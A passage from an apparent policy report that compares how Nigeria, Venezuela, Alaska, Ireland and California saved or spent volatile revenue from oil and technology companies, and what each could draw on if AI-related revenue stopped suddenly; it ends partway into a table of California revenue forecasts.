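The authority has kept its money, though. At the end of 2025 it had total assets of $3.42 billion, of which the government had contributed $2.06 billion, according to Nairametrics' *NSIA reports 91% drop in profits in 2025* (2026). Profits fell from $1.24 billion to $107 million that year, largely because currency gains from 2024 did not recur. Most of the 2024 profit came from a steep fall in the naira, which raised the value of assets linked to the dollar.

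Roy and colleagues think the authority does better partly because it has to protect its reputation with foreign investors, and its separate legal existence must also help. But the governors have never had much to gain by raiding it. The board assigned a fifth of the money to the stabilization fund, and a fifth of today's assets would be about $680 million, or $3 for each Nigerian. The law doesn't limit how much of that fund the government can use in a single slump, so one bad year could empty it.

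Nigeria does not seem to have gone back to saving its windfalls. *Nigeria No Longer Saving Excess Crude Earnings* (Itsibor, 2025) reported that the old account had stayed almost empty even after oil rose above the benchmark. According to PwC's *How the global energy shock could potentially reshape Nigeria's economic outlook* (2026), conflict in the Middle East pushed oil to $103 a barrel in March 2026, against a benchmark of $64.85, making a much larger windfall possible.

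### Venezuela's fund of 1998

Venezuela set up its stabilization fund, known by its Spanish initials FIEM, in 1998, when oil was very cheap. Caracas Chronicles' *The Tragically Forgotten FIEM* (2005), a post on a blog critical of the later government, credits the economist José Toro Hardy and Luis Giusti, the head of the state oil company, with persuading President Rafael Caldera's government to create it. Under the fund's rules, the government deposited the extra revenue when the oil price was above its average for the previous five years, and could withdraw money when the price fell below that average.

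Hugo Chávez became president in February 1999 and amended the rule within months. The fund would now receive half of the revenue above a fixed price of $9 a barrel. Deposits would not necessarily shrink, or might shrink only slightly. If oil sold for $25 and the five-year average was $16, for example, the original rule would save $9 a barrel and the amended one $8. The more important change gave Chávez much wider freedom to spend the money, including on social programmes and debt.

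Oil prices then more than doubled, and the fund grew quickly. Central Banking's *Venezuela reserves at highest for almost 3 years* recorded $3.22 billion in the fund on its way up, beside $17.34 billion in the central bank's ordinary reserves. The year-end balances were approximately as follows:

| End of year | Stabilization fund, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.2 |
| 2000 | 4.6 |
| 2001 | 6.2 |
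| 2002 | 2.9 |
| 2003 | 0.7 |
| 2008 | 0.8 |
| 2011 | Almost nothing |

Even at the peak, new debt offset part of Venezuela's savings. The government ran a budget deficit of around 4 per cent of GDP in 2001 and borrowed at home while it paid into the fund.

Late in 2001, with oil prices falling, a second amendment suspended deposits, and later changes extended the suspension. The government withdrew more than $3 billion from the fund during 2002, a year of recession and a failed coup. In December, managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force Chávez out, and oil output fell by more than two thirds within weeks.

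The strike is unusually relevant to an emergency withdrawal of AI because it is one of the few cases in which an oil exporter lost most of its volatile revenue almost at once. Venezuela exported about $22 billion of oil in 2001. At that rate, the $2.9 billion left in the fund at the end of 2002 would have replaced about seven weeks of exports. The fund's balance a year earlier would have lasted more than twice as long. The government survived by imposing currency controls and regaining control of the oilfields, and by the end of 2003 it had used most of the money left in the fund.

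Venezuela's rules kept improving on paper. The 1999 constitution requires a stabilization fund, and a later law added multi-year budgets and a yearly policy agreement between the finance ministry and the central bank. But *The political economy of the budget process*, a study of the country's budgeting, found that the government never fully applied the law. It signed the first agreement in 2003 and dropped it almost immediately, citing the state of the economy.

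### Where Venezuela's oil money went after 2003

Venezuela soon had far more oil money than before. Caracas Chronicles' *FIEM Fatale* (2009) calculates that the oil price was above its five-year average in every year from 2001 to 2008, by about $30 a barrel in 2008. If the country exported about 2 million barrels a day, it would have saved roughly $22 billion in 2008 alone under the original rule. The stabilization fund, which still existed under a slightly different name, held $0.8 billion.

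Chávez sent the money to funds he controlled. In 2005 his majority in the National Assembly changed the central bank law to make the bank hand over any reserves above an "adequate" level. The money went to a new National Development Fund (Fonden), which also received payments from the state oil company. The Banco Central de Venezuela's *Estados Financieros al 31/12/2008* probably show part of the cost. They contain a negative entry of 9.2 billion bolívares, about $4.3 billion at the official exchange rate, under adequate reserves.

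By 2012 Fonden had received around $100 billion, about sixteen times what the stabilization fund held at the end of 2001. The president decided how to spend it, outside the ordinary budget. Chávez's supporters argued that houses, clinics and factories were worth more to Venezuelans than low-interest American bonds. That may well have been true of some projects, but money already spent on a half-built factory can't be used to pay salaries when the oil price falls.

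The state also paid for some imports directly from Fonden and from a fund financed by Chinese loans, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Trouble With Those International Reserve Numbers* (2013). It disclosed neither fund's balance, so nobody outside the government could tell how much cash was left. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, Venezuela had no usable buffer of any size. Output per person fell by about 30 per cent between 2013 and 2016, though price controls and years of neglect in the oil industry also caused much of the decline.

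### Were they simply too poor to save?

Poverty does not explain why the funds were emptied, although it makes saving harder because every dollar in a fund could have paid for something urgent. At the end of 2008, Nigeria's account held almost as much as Chile's stabilization fund, even though Nigeria's income per person was only $1,400 a year, a small fraction of Chile's. The money was still there when the recession came.

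Venezuela fits the theory even less well. It was never among the poorest countries, and it put more into its stabilization fund between 1999 and 2001, when oil was fairly cheap, than in the years when oil made it much richer.

Sceptics could argue more convincingly that both funds were small compared with the revenue they were meant to stabilize. Even at its peak, Nigeria's account could have replaced the country's oil and gas revenue for only a little over four months. Both governments had shown that they could save for an ordinary slump, but neither had come close to saving enough for a complete loss of that revenue.

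### Many claimants or one president

The two failures call for different remedies. Venezuela needed an institution that could refuse the president, such as an independent legislature or a court. In Nigeria, withdrawals were supposed to need the agreement of all three levels of government, but this didn't protect the fund because all three wanted the money. Requiring more signatures on a withdrawal helps only if at least one signatory would rather save.

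The constitutions were not decisive either. Nigeria's gave the governors a strong argument against saving, but Chávez's government emptied Venezuela's stabilization fund even though the constitution required one.

A federal country that taxed AI could easily end up with Nigeria's problem if its states were entitled to part of the revenue. It could give each state its own account within the fund, so that a governor who saved could count on having the money later. NEITI's simpler proposal for Nigeria is to pay all three levels of government a regular dividend from the fund, so that they have a reason to leave the rest in the fund.

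## Alaska's two savings funds and the yearly dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil savings since 1982. The money comes from the Permanent Fund, a savings fund that held $91.9 billion in June 2026, roughly $125,000 for each Alaskan. The state also has a stabilization fund, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, which pays no dividend and lost 93 per cent of its money in the eight years after June 2014. The contrast suggests that a dividend protects the fund that pays it, although politicians who want large dividends have also tried to pay for them with what remains of the budget reserve.

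### Who can spend what

In 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline, voters approved the Permanent Fund by 75,588 votes to 38,518. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of mineral royalties and lease payments to go into the fund. This rule doesn't cover production or company taxes, so most oil revenue still goes into the budget. The state may invest the fund's principal but may not spend it. Changing that would take the approval of two thirds of each chamber of the legislature and a public vote.

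The constitution does not protect the fund's earnings in the same way. Interest, rent and profits from selling assets go into a separate account, the *earnings reserve*, which the legislature can spend by simple majority. Legislators can also move some of the earnings into the principal to offset inflation. They approved no such transfer for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, though it would have been about $1.5 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

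The Constitutional Budget Reserve dates from 1990. It receives the money the state wins in disputes over mineral revenue, such as back taxes from oil companies, so its deposits depend more on lawsuits than on the price of oil. Legislators need a three-quarters vote in each chamber to spend from it, which means 30 representatives and 15 senators. A simple majority is enough only when the state has less money available than it budgeted the year before. That rarely happens, because the earnings reserve counts as available money.

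| | Balance in 2026, $ billion | Vote needed to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent Fund principal | 73.8 | None possible without changing the constitution |
| Earnings reserve | 18.1 | Simple majority |
| Constitutional Budget Reserve | 3.0 | Three quarters of each chamber |

The legislature created the dividend by ordinary law, and the constitution doesn't mention it. The first version paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck that version down in 1982, so the state pays everyone the same amount. Under the formula still in the law, roughly half of the fund's average yearly income over five years should go to dividends. Someone who has received every payment has collected about $54,000, according to *Revisiting The Permanent Fund Compact* (Johnston, 2026), a summary of a public forum in Anchorage.

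### The fall in oil prices

In the 2013 fiscal year, Alaska had $6.9 billion in *unrestricted revenue*, the money that legislators can spend on any purpose. Oil supplied about 92 per cent of it, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Revenue Sources Book* (2013). The state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and had no sales tax. By the 2016 fiscal year, after the price of oil collapsed, unrestricted revenue had fallen to about $1.5 billion.

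Few governments have come as close as Alaska to losing their main source of revenue altogether. In June 2014 the budget reserve held $12.8 billion, enough to replace two years of oil revenue at the 2013 level. The table combines balances from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Constitutional Budget Reserve* with the dividend each resident received later in the year. The dividends for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include an extra payment for energy costs.

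| Year | Budget reserve in June, $ billion | Dividend, $ |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12.8 | 1,884 |
| 2015 | 10.1 | 2,072 |
| 2016 | 7.3 | 1,022 |
| 2017 | 3.9 | 1,100 |
| 2018 | 2.4 | 1,600 |
| 2019 | 1.8 | 1,606 |
| 2020 | 2.0 | 992 |
| 2021 | 1.1 | 1,114 |
| 2022 | 0.9 | 3,284 |
| 2023 | 2.6 | 1,312 |
| 2024 | 2.7 | 1,702 |
| 2025 | 2.9 | 1,000 |
| 2026 | 3.0 (January) | 1,200 |

For about four years, the reserve let Alaska keep its schools and police running without an income tax while legislators argued about what should replace the oil money. The House passed an income tax in 2017, but the Senate rejected it by 15 votes to 4. By the middle of 2018, more than 80 per cent of the reserve was gone.

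The three-quarters rule did not prevent this. A minority could block a withdrawal, but only by accepting deep cuts, new taxes or a government shutdown. It usually did better by agreeing to the withdrawal in return for something it wanted. In 2026, for instance, six Republican senators used their votes on the reserve to shrink a spending bill, News From The States reported.

### The veto of 2016

Governor Bill Walker, an independent, vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The veto didn't help pay for that year's budget, because the money stayed in the earnings reserve. Angela Rodell, who ran the Permanent Fund at the time, later said the state should have given the money to something specific, such as education, and told Alaskans what they were getting for it.

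Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two former senators sued, arguing that the dividend law entitled residents to the full amount without a yearly vote. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that the fund's income is state revenue like any other, so the legislature must vote to spend it and the governor may veto the spending.

The formula remained in the law, but legislators no longer had to follow it. They have since set the dividend each year in the budget, through the same negotiations as spending on schools and roads.

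### The 2018 draw rule

With the budget reserve nearly empty, the legislature turned to the Permanent Fund. A 2018 law initially limited the yearly withdrawal, or *draw*, to 5.25 per cent of the fund's average value over five years. The limit has been 5 per cent since July 2021. The draw comes from the earnings reserve and pays for dividends and public services.

For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average was about $80 billion and the draw was $4.0 billion. The five-year period ends a full year before the budget year starts, so legislators know early how much they will have. Averaging, which Norway's guideline does not use, also softens the effect of a crash. If a previously stable fund lost 35 per cent of its value, the draw would fall by only about 7 per cent in the first year affected.

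Alaska's percentage is higher than Norway's 3 per cent, though, and the Permanent Fund needs to earn 5 per cent a year after inflation to sustain its draw. According to a consultant's figures reported by Johnston, a 5 per cent draw would have been more than the fund earned after inflation in 14 of 30 five-year periods, and a 4.5 per cent draw would have been more in 11.

Drawing too much could leave the state short of spendable money long before the fund ran out. In 2023 independent observers warned that the earnings reserve might be empty within four years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year, but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. The state could then have been legally unable to pay a dividend or its teachers, even with tens of billions of dollars in the principal. Good returns have since made this less urgent. The fund earned 12.4 per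 cent in the year to June 2026, and the earnings reserve held more than four times the next draw.

The fund has replaced oil as the state's main source of money. The draw on it provides 59 per cent of unrestricted revenue in the fiscal year to June 2027, based on the Alaska Office of Management and Budget's *Overview of the FY2027 Governor’s Amended Budget* (2026). Oil provides about a quarter, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska forecasters predict Iran war’s disruption of oil industry will linger* (2026).

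The 2018 law didn't say how to divide the draw between dividends and services. A full dividend under the old formula would have been about $3,650 in 2026 and would have cost almost $2.4 billion, about 59 per cent of the draw.

### Does the dividend protect the fund?

People who believe the dividend protects the fund argue that everyone notices a smaller cheque, even though few voters will ever read the fund's accounts. A politician who wants to raid the fund therefore has to face hundreds of thousands of people with money at stake.

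Comparing the budget reserve with the Permanent Fund's earnings reserve tests this argument better than comparing it with the fund's principal, which the constitution forbids legislators to spend. Between 2014 and 2018, legislators spent most of the budget reserve, which required a three-quarters vote, but left alone the earnings reserve, which they could have spent with a simple majority. The most likely reason is that the dividend came from the earnings reserve. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80 per cent of voters had opposed using some of the Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for government.

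But this kind of protection can be expensive. Dave Rose, the fund's first director, wrote that legislators in the 1990s let roads and schools decay because they feared voters would accuse them of raiding the "dividend fund". Carolyn Hall, a state representative who wants to pause the dividend, makes a similar complaint about recent budgets. In the 2026 fiscal year, dividends cost $685 million and the capital budget was about $180 million. Alaska has put off $2.4 billion of repairs to public buildings and other property, which is a kind of debt.

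The Legislative Finance Division's *A Frank Budget Conversation* (2026) finds that spending on state agencies fell by 16.6 per cent after inflation between the 2015 and 2026 fiscal years. The dividend can't be the only cause, because legislators cut it too. The University of Alaska's economic research institute, ISER (2026), estimates that between 2016 and 2026 yearly spending fell by $1 billion on dividends and $1.6 billion on operations, in 2025 prices. The cut in dividends was proportionally much deeper, at close to 60 per cent compared with about a quarter for operations.

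Critics also blame the dividend for Alaska's lack of an income or sales tax. It probably does make new taxes harder to pass. Will Stapp, a Republican representative who defends the dividend, opposes a statewide income or sales tax while the state pays a dividend. That's reasonable, because the state would be collecting money from residents and then sending some of it back. But the dividend didn't originally cause the lack of an income tax, since the state abolished that tax two years before the first payment. Wyoming also has no income tax, and it has never paid a dividend.

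Cutting the dividend has become Alaska's substitute for a tax. A cut of $1,000 costs a family of four $4,000, whether it earns $40,000 or $400,000. KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reported that economists therefore compare such cuts to a regressive tax. Research cited by Hall suggests the dividend reduces poverty in Alaska by about a fifth, so the objection is serious. Stapp adds that the dividend disciplines the government, because legislators have to justify each programme against the cash voters could have had instead.

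### The budget of 2026

Governor Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won office in 2018 after promising full dividends. He proposed a full dividend again for the budget year starting in July 2026, and planned to balance the budget by taking $1.5 billion from the budget reserve, about half of what it held.

In March the House voted 22 to 18 to use the reserve as a backstop for the current year's budget, eight votes short of the required three quarters, because too many in the Republican minority refused. In April most of that minority supported a dividend of about $3,800, which would have required nearly $1.5 billion from the same reserve. Three minority members joined the majority to remove the withdrawal, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the state couldn't afford it.

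War in Iran had meanwhile raised the oil price, which erased an expected deficit of $500 million. The final dividend was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. Dividends have been larger in each of the last three election years than in the year before. The wish to win votes may explain some of the increase, but extra oil money also helped pay for it.

The record since 2016 only partly supports the protective argument. Alaskans defended the dividend rather than the savings as a whole, and even the dividend fell well below the amount set by the legal formula. Legislators have so far kept to the 5 per cent limit, although a simple majority could change it. They may have done so as much to protect the budget as to protect the dividend, because overspending the fund would now also endanger most of the money for schools and troopers.

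Disagreement over the dividend has delayed stronger protection for the fund. For more than twenty years, its trustees have wanted to merge the principal and the earnings reserve and set a constitutional limit on the draw. The Alaska Legislature's *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw* says that this would protect 95 per cent of the fund. At the Anchorage forum, the journalist Larry Persily explained that the amendment keeps failing because some legislators will support it only if it guarantees the dividend, and others will oppose it if it does. It once came within one vote of reaching the ballot.

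Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat who won the governorship in November 2026, plans to try again. He also expects to propose a "moderate" dividend, according to Inquisitr's *Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Alaska Democrat elected governor since 1998, AP projects*.

### If the oil money stopped now

Alaska depends on oil much less than it did in 2014. Its general budget receives roughly $1.6 billion a year from oil. If that revenue stopped, the $3 billion in the budget reserve could replace it for almost two years. The Permanent Fund would also lose its royalty deposits, but these were $535 million in the 2026 fiscal year, less than 1 per cent of the fund's value.

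However, the government might have trouble getting the money quickly. In March 2026 a majority wanted to use the reserve, but the vote failed because it needed three-quarters. A three-quarters rule could also keep a government from using its reserve just after it ordered an emergency withdrawal of AI, if the minority disagreed with the order. Spending from the earnings reserve takes only a simple majority, but about a third of the Permanent Fund's assets are in private companies, property and infrastructure, which are slow to sell. The fund could raise the first few billion from its bonds and cash.

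Legislators could also cut the dividend, as they did after 2016. Cancelling a $1,200 dividend would free about $800 million, or half a year of oil revenue. An AI dividend could serve as a similar reserve, but residents would lose the payment at the same time as some of them lost their jobs.

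## Ireland and California, where the volatile revenue comes from technology companies

Ireland and California both depend heavily on a few technology companies for revenue. Ireland taxes the companies' profits, while California taxes their shareholders, including employees paid partly in shares. Both governments must by law save some of this revenue, so their savings are the closest existing equivalent to a buffer for AI revenue. But Ireland has locked away most of its savings until 2041, and California has drawn on its reserve during an AI boom.

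### Ireland's corporation tax

Ireland collected about €4.6 billion in corporation tax in 2014 and about €28 billion in 2024, not counting back taxes from Apple. Most of the increase came from multinational companies. From 2015, several of them moved patents and software rights to Irish subsidiaries, so Ireland now taxes profits on sales made in much of the world. The government expected €34.1 billion for 2026, or 31 per cent of its tax revenue, according to eolas Magazine.

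Ten groups pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, and three of them paid about a third of it between 2017 and 2021. Tax records are confidential, but Microsoft, Google, Meta and the drug company Pfizer all have large operations in the country. If a single company moved its patents elsewhere, Ireland could lose billions of euros a year.

So far, receipts have mostly exceeded forecasts. In the middle of 2024 officials expected €24.5 billion in corporation tax for the year, and by October they expected €29.5 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Corporation tax receipts forecast to swell to €37bn a year by 2030* (2024). The increase in the minimum rate for large groups from 12.5 to 15 per cent should add about €3 billion in 2026 and another €2 billion in 2027. But the mid-2024 forecast proved €5 billion too low within a few months, and a future forecast could presumably be too high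 by as much.

The Department of Finance estimates how much corporation tax is a *windfall*, meaning the part that activity in the Irish economy cannot explain. For 2026 it expected a budget surplus of just over €5 billion with the windfall and a deficit of €13.6 billion without it, according to The Irish Times' *Underlying State budget deficit expected to jump to almost €14bn next year* (2025). The expected windfall was therefore nearly €19 billion, or 55 per cent of corporation tax. Officials use the estimate to separate lasting revenue from the rest, much as Chile uses its reference price. Chile's rule then limits what the government may spend, but Irish ministers may spend the windfall.

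They have spent more of it each year. The table uses figures from the *Fiscal Assessment Report November 2025* (2025) by the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, Ireland's independent budget watchdog.

| € billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance | 23 | 10 | 5 |
| Budget balance without the windfall | −5 | −7 | −14 |
| Windfall (the difference) | 28 | 17 | 19 |

Ireland's windfall for 2024 includes about €14 billion in back taxes and interest from Apple. Excluding windfall revenue, the country's deficit nearly tripled in two years, although the economy was growing strongly.

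The outlook for 2026 later improved. Figures in the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) imply that without the windfall, Ireland would run a deficit of about €11 billion that year, or 3.1 per cent of national income. The council's measure of national income leaves out much of the multinationals' profit. The council expects spending to grow faster than other revenue, which would widen this deficit to about €21 billion, or 4.8 per cent, by 2030.

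### A pension fund that bought banks

Ireland had already tried saving during a boom. From 2001 the government paid 1 per cent of national income a year into the National Pensions Reserve Fund, and the law forbade withdrawals before 2025. At the end of 2007 the fund held about €21 billion. In 2008 it lost about 30 per cent on its investments, just as revenue from taxes on house sales and construction collapsed. Total tax revenue fell by about a third between 2007 and 2010.

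In 2009 parliament changed the law so that the finance minister could order the fund to invest in failing banks. By 2011 ministers had put €20.7 billion from the fund into Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland. The money helped because lenders were charging Ireland rising interest rates, but the government still needed a rescue from the European Union and the IMF at the end of 2010. It later recovered much of the money by selling shares in the banks. What was left in the pension fund went into a new fund for investment in the Irish economy.

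The fund had therefore kept its money through the boom, and the government could draw on it quickly in an emergency nobody had planned for. But the fund had already lost value in the same crisis, and the government lifted the legal ban on withdrawals once it badly needed the money.

A second fund, the rainy-day fund that the government opened in 2019, was too small to matter much. It started with €1.5 billion, and the government planned to add €500 million a year but had added nothing when the pandemic began. The government spent the whole fund in 2020, covering about 8 per cent of that year's deficit.

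Ministers refilled the fund with €6 billion of corporation tax in 2022 and 2023. They closed it in 2024 and used the money to start two new funds, according to IFSC's *First annual transfer of 0.8% of GDP into Future Ireland Fund*.

### The two funds of 2024

The Future Ireland Fund is a savings fund meant to help cover the costs of the country's ageing population. By law, the government pays in 0.8 per cent of GDP every year until 2035 and may not withdraw anything before 2041.

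The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund is closer to a stabilization fund. It receives €2 billion a year until 2030, some of it for environmental projects. In a serious downturn, the government may also spend up to a quarter of the fund in one year on public investment, which Ireland cut sharply after the financial crisis.

The deposits do not depend on a forecast of lasting revenue, so ministers cannot shrink them by forecasting optimistically, as Nigerian politicians did when they raised the oil benchmark. The deposits also grow little when the windfall grows. If a multinational's profits added €1 billion to Irish GDP, the yearly payment would rise by only €8 million. In 2025 the government paid €6.1 billion into the two funds, according to The Irish Times' *State could gain €34bn in corporation tax next year, says Donohoe* (2025). That was a little over a third of the windfall.

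A fixed deposit can also lead a government to borrow in order to save, as Ghana did. The Irish Times' *State's underlying exchequer deficit widens to €4.2bn* (2025) reported that Ireland's underlying cash deficit more than doubled to €4.2 billion in the first ten months of 2025, mainly because of transfers to the funds. The budget as a whole was still in surplus that year, because money moved into a fund doesn't count as spending in the wider accounts.

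Ireland may soon fund part of its planned deposits through new borrowing rather than corporation tax. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Council letter regarding funds* (2026) warned that, on the government's own forecasts, surpluses after 2027 will be too small to cover the deposits. The council projects that gross debt will rise from €208 billion in 2026 to €240 billion in 2030. The debt would still shrink as a percentage of national income, and Ireland can borrow far more cheaply than Ghana.

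### Saving one euro in seven

The fiscal council measures the government's caution by comparing the budget surplus with total corporation tax. The surplus equalled 32 per cent of the tax in 2025, and the government planned 15 per cent for 2026. The council called this "risky" and "a marked shift in policy", according to The Irish Times' *Plan to save just 15% of corporation tax windfall next year* (2025).

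Paschal Donohoe, who presented the 2026 budget as finance minister, accepted in *Statement by Minister Donohoe on Budget 2026* that relying too much on the tax was a risk, and offered the two funds as part of the answer. His successor, Simon Harris, defended the size of the budget. Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025) reported that he told the council the government needed it to move away from temporary measures and to pay for infrastructure.

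Harris has a reasonable case on infrastructure, because Ireland is short of housing, water pipes and electricity lines, and a government can delay a new project if the money runs out. The argument is weaker for permanent commitments, such as the same budget's cut in value added tax for restaurants, which a later government would have to reverse in a slump.

The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council made much the same criticism in its *Pre Budget 2027 Statement* (2026), objecting that spending would grow faster than the economy could sustain and make Ireland even more dependent on corporation tax. The council wants a domestic fiscal rule set out in law, and larger surpluses so that the government does not have to borrow to fill the funds.

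The law on the funds lets the government reduce or stop the deposits if its finances deteriorate. In August 2026 the council found no such deterioration and expected none in 2027, so it advised the government to keep making the deposits. This is a useful check, because ministers who wanted to skip a deposit would have to contradict a published assessment. However, no comparable check limits how much of the remaining windfall they may spend.

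### What Ireland could use in an emergency

If the windfall had stopped in 2026, Ireland would have needed to replace about €11 billion a year, since it was saving the rest. The two funds had received about €16 billion by the end of 2025, enough to cover the gap for almost a year and a half. By 2030 the same sum would last about nine months, although the funds should be much larger by then.

Under the present law, the government could not use most of this money. The infrastructure fund had received €4 billion, of which the government could have spent a quarter on public investment. That €1 billion would have covered the gap for about five weeks. Parliament could unlock the Future Ireland Fund early, as it did the pension fund in 2009. But if it did so during a market crash, the fund would probably have to sell shares at low prices. Any broad portfolio of world shares also includes the American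 technology companies that pay much of Ireland's corporation tax.

Ireland would probably rely on borrowing at first. Its gross debt is below 60 per cent of national income, so lenders would have little reason to refuse unless they feared that the windfall would not return.

An emergency withdrawal of AI would probably remove only part of the windfall, because drug companies pay much of it and technology companies would still earn money from advertising, phones and older software. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of AI's share. The clearest evidence on how AI affects public revenue comes from California.

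### How AI share prices reach California's budget

California gets about 60 per cent of its *General Fund*, the account that pays for most public services, from income tax. The state taxes profits on shares at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 per cent. The richest 1 per cent of Californians pay nearly half of this income tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI stock gains boost California revenue by $11 billion* (2025).

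Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in *restricted stock units*, which are promises to hand over shares on a set date. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives California's legislature nonpartisan budget advice, explains that the shares are taxed as ordinary pay at their price on that date. The employer usually sells some of them and sends the proceeds to the tax authorities.

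Suppose a company promises an engineer 100 shares when they are worth $100 each. If the price has risen to $300 by the time she receives them, her taxable pay is $30,000 instead of $10,000, and the state immediately collects about $3,000 instead of $1,000. When the share price falls, the state's revenue falls too, often within weeks, because many employees receive shares every month or quarter.

*California Economy and Taxes* (2025), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, estimates that tax withheld from such pay now exceeds $10 billion a year. This tax accounted for a quarter of the growth in total income tax withholding in the first months of the 2025–26 budget year. In the first half of 2024, share awards at four companies produced almost 10 per cent of total withholding. The analyst Chas Alamo, who follows the companies' results, told CalMatters (2026) that the boost came from a fairly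 small number of employees and could fade if the AI market weakened.

Capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares, matter even more. In one recent forecast, the California Department of Finance raised its estimate of income tax revenue by $36.7 billion. It attributed $21.2 billion of the increase to capital gains and $13.3 billion to tax withheld from pay. Not all of either sum comes from AI, since investors also sell shares in other industries and pay rises for other reasons.

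California's income tax revenue rose by nearly half in three years, to about $150 billion in 2025–26. The Legislative Analyst's Office says this was double the usual pace, and attributes it to rising share prices and the AI boom. At the usual pace, income tax revenue would have been roughly $25 billion lower, a difference of about a tenth of General Fund revenue. That tenth is a rough estimate of the share that comes from AI. It could be too high, because some of the growth was a recovery from a slump just before the three years began, or too low, because AI companies and their staff were already paying tax before the boom.

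### The reserve rule of 2014

Voters approved California's present reserve system, Proposition 2, in 2014. It works in five steps:

1. Each year the state sets aside 1.5 per cent of General Fund tax revenue.
2. If taxes on capital gains exceed 8 per cent of that revenue, the state also sets aside the excess, after giving schools the share the constitution guarantees them.
3. Half of the total goes into the reserve, called the Budget Stabilization Account. The other half pays off debts, mainly for pensions and retired employees' health care.
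4. In each of the next two years, officials recalculate the deposit using newer revenue figures and add whatever is missing.
5. Once the reserve reaches 10 per cent of General Fund tax revenue, further deposits go to infrastructure instead.

The table applies the first three steps to a boom year. It assumes that schools are entitled to 40 per cent of the excess.

| Example year | $ billion |
|---|---|
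| General Fund tax revenue | 225 |
| Yearly base amount, 1.5 per cent | 3.4 |
| Taxes on capital gains | 30 |
| Threshold, 8 per cent of tax revenue | 18 |
| Excess over the threshold | 12 |
| Excess after the schools' share | 7.2 |
| Total set aside | 10.6 |
| Paid into the reserve | 5.3 |
| Paid towards debt | 5.3 |

Unlike Ireland's fixed payments, these deposits grow with the windfall, and the state doesn't have to estimate a normal share price. But only about 30 cents of each extra dollar above the threshold goes into the reserve at first. Another 30 cents reduces debt, which also strengthens the state's finances. The remaining 40 cents goes to schools, which may well spend it on lasting commitments such as teachers' salaries.

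The rule also counts only tax on capital gains. When share awards rise in value, the extra tax is classed as tax on pay, so it does not help trigger the larger deposit. A version of the rule designed for AI-derived revenue would need to include that tax.

The state can withdraw money or skip a deposit only if the governor declares a *budget emergency* and the legislature passes a bill, which needs only a simple majority. An emergency can be a natural disaster or a shortage of money, which the constitution defines as too little revenue to maintain the highest level of spending in the past three budgets, adjusted for inflation and population. The state can normally take at most half of the reserve in the first year of an emergency.

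The state can therefore have an emergency without a recession. If the legislature expands services in a boom, the higher spending becomes the benchmark, and revenue can fall short of it just by returning to normal.

### Spending the reserve in a boom

Sisney notes in *From big surpluses to projected deficits* that California's reserve held more than $16 billion before the pandemic, close to its limit. In 2020 the state used almost half of it to cover an expected deficit that never appeared. Share prices recovered within months, and by 2022 the state had a surplus of nearly $100 billion.

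California enlarged many services during those good years. General Fund spending rose from $146 billion in 2019–20 to $248 billion in the governor's proposal for 2026–27, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The office concluded that the state could not afford both its existing services and the new ones without changing its taxes.

Share prices then fell in 2022, and income tax over two years came in $65 billion below what the state had budgeted. In June 2024 the legislature closed the resulting gap partly by planning withdrawals from the reserve for that budget and the next. Revenue soon recovered, but the state went ahead with the withdrawals and also suspended deposits:

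| Budget year | Withdrawn, $ billion | Deposits suspended, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2025–26 | 7 | 7 |

The reserve is therefore about $20 billion smaller than it would otherwise be. The Legislative Analyst's Office argued in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) that the state should keep such measures for downturns. In May 2026 it urged the legislature to put the $20 billion back while income tax revenue was booming.

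In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's Democratic leaders faced the cost of the Los Angeles wildfires, higher bills for Medi-Cal (the state's health insurance for people on low incomes) and losses of federal money, for which they largely blamed President Donald Trump. Using the reserve let them avoid deep cuts to social services, according to CalMatters' *California's budget outlook is grim. Here's what you need to know* (2025). Newsom's finance department points out that he built up record reserves earlier in his term, and that the June 2026 budget was meant to balance for two years.

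The defence is fairly convincing for the original 2024 plan, because state revenue had just fallen sharply, but much less so for the June 2026 budget. That budget suspended a $5.4 billion deposit while adding $5.7 billion of new discretionary spending, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's August overview. Most of the new spending was for one year, and $1 billion of it delayed cuts to Medi-Cal clinics. The state could have made the whole deposit by leaving out the new spending.

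California also put $6.4 billion into a separate holding account, which it plans to empty the next year. The account may keep legislators from committing the money too early, but neither the Department of Finance nor the Legislative Analyst's Office counts it as a reserve.

California should have $19.6 billion in reserves for general use at the end of the 2026–27 budget year, including $15.1 billion in the Budget Stabilization Account. It also has a $29 billion "wall of debt", the analyst's office's term for payments the state put off and money it borrowed from other state funds to balance recent budgets. Because this debt alone exceeds the reserves, California has no net savings from the AI boom.

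### What a market fall would cost

California's officials have often raised their forecasts shortly before a slump. The table uses figures from the Legislative Analyst's Office:

| Spring forecast | Upgrade, $ billion | Later fall in revenue, $ billion | Year of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
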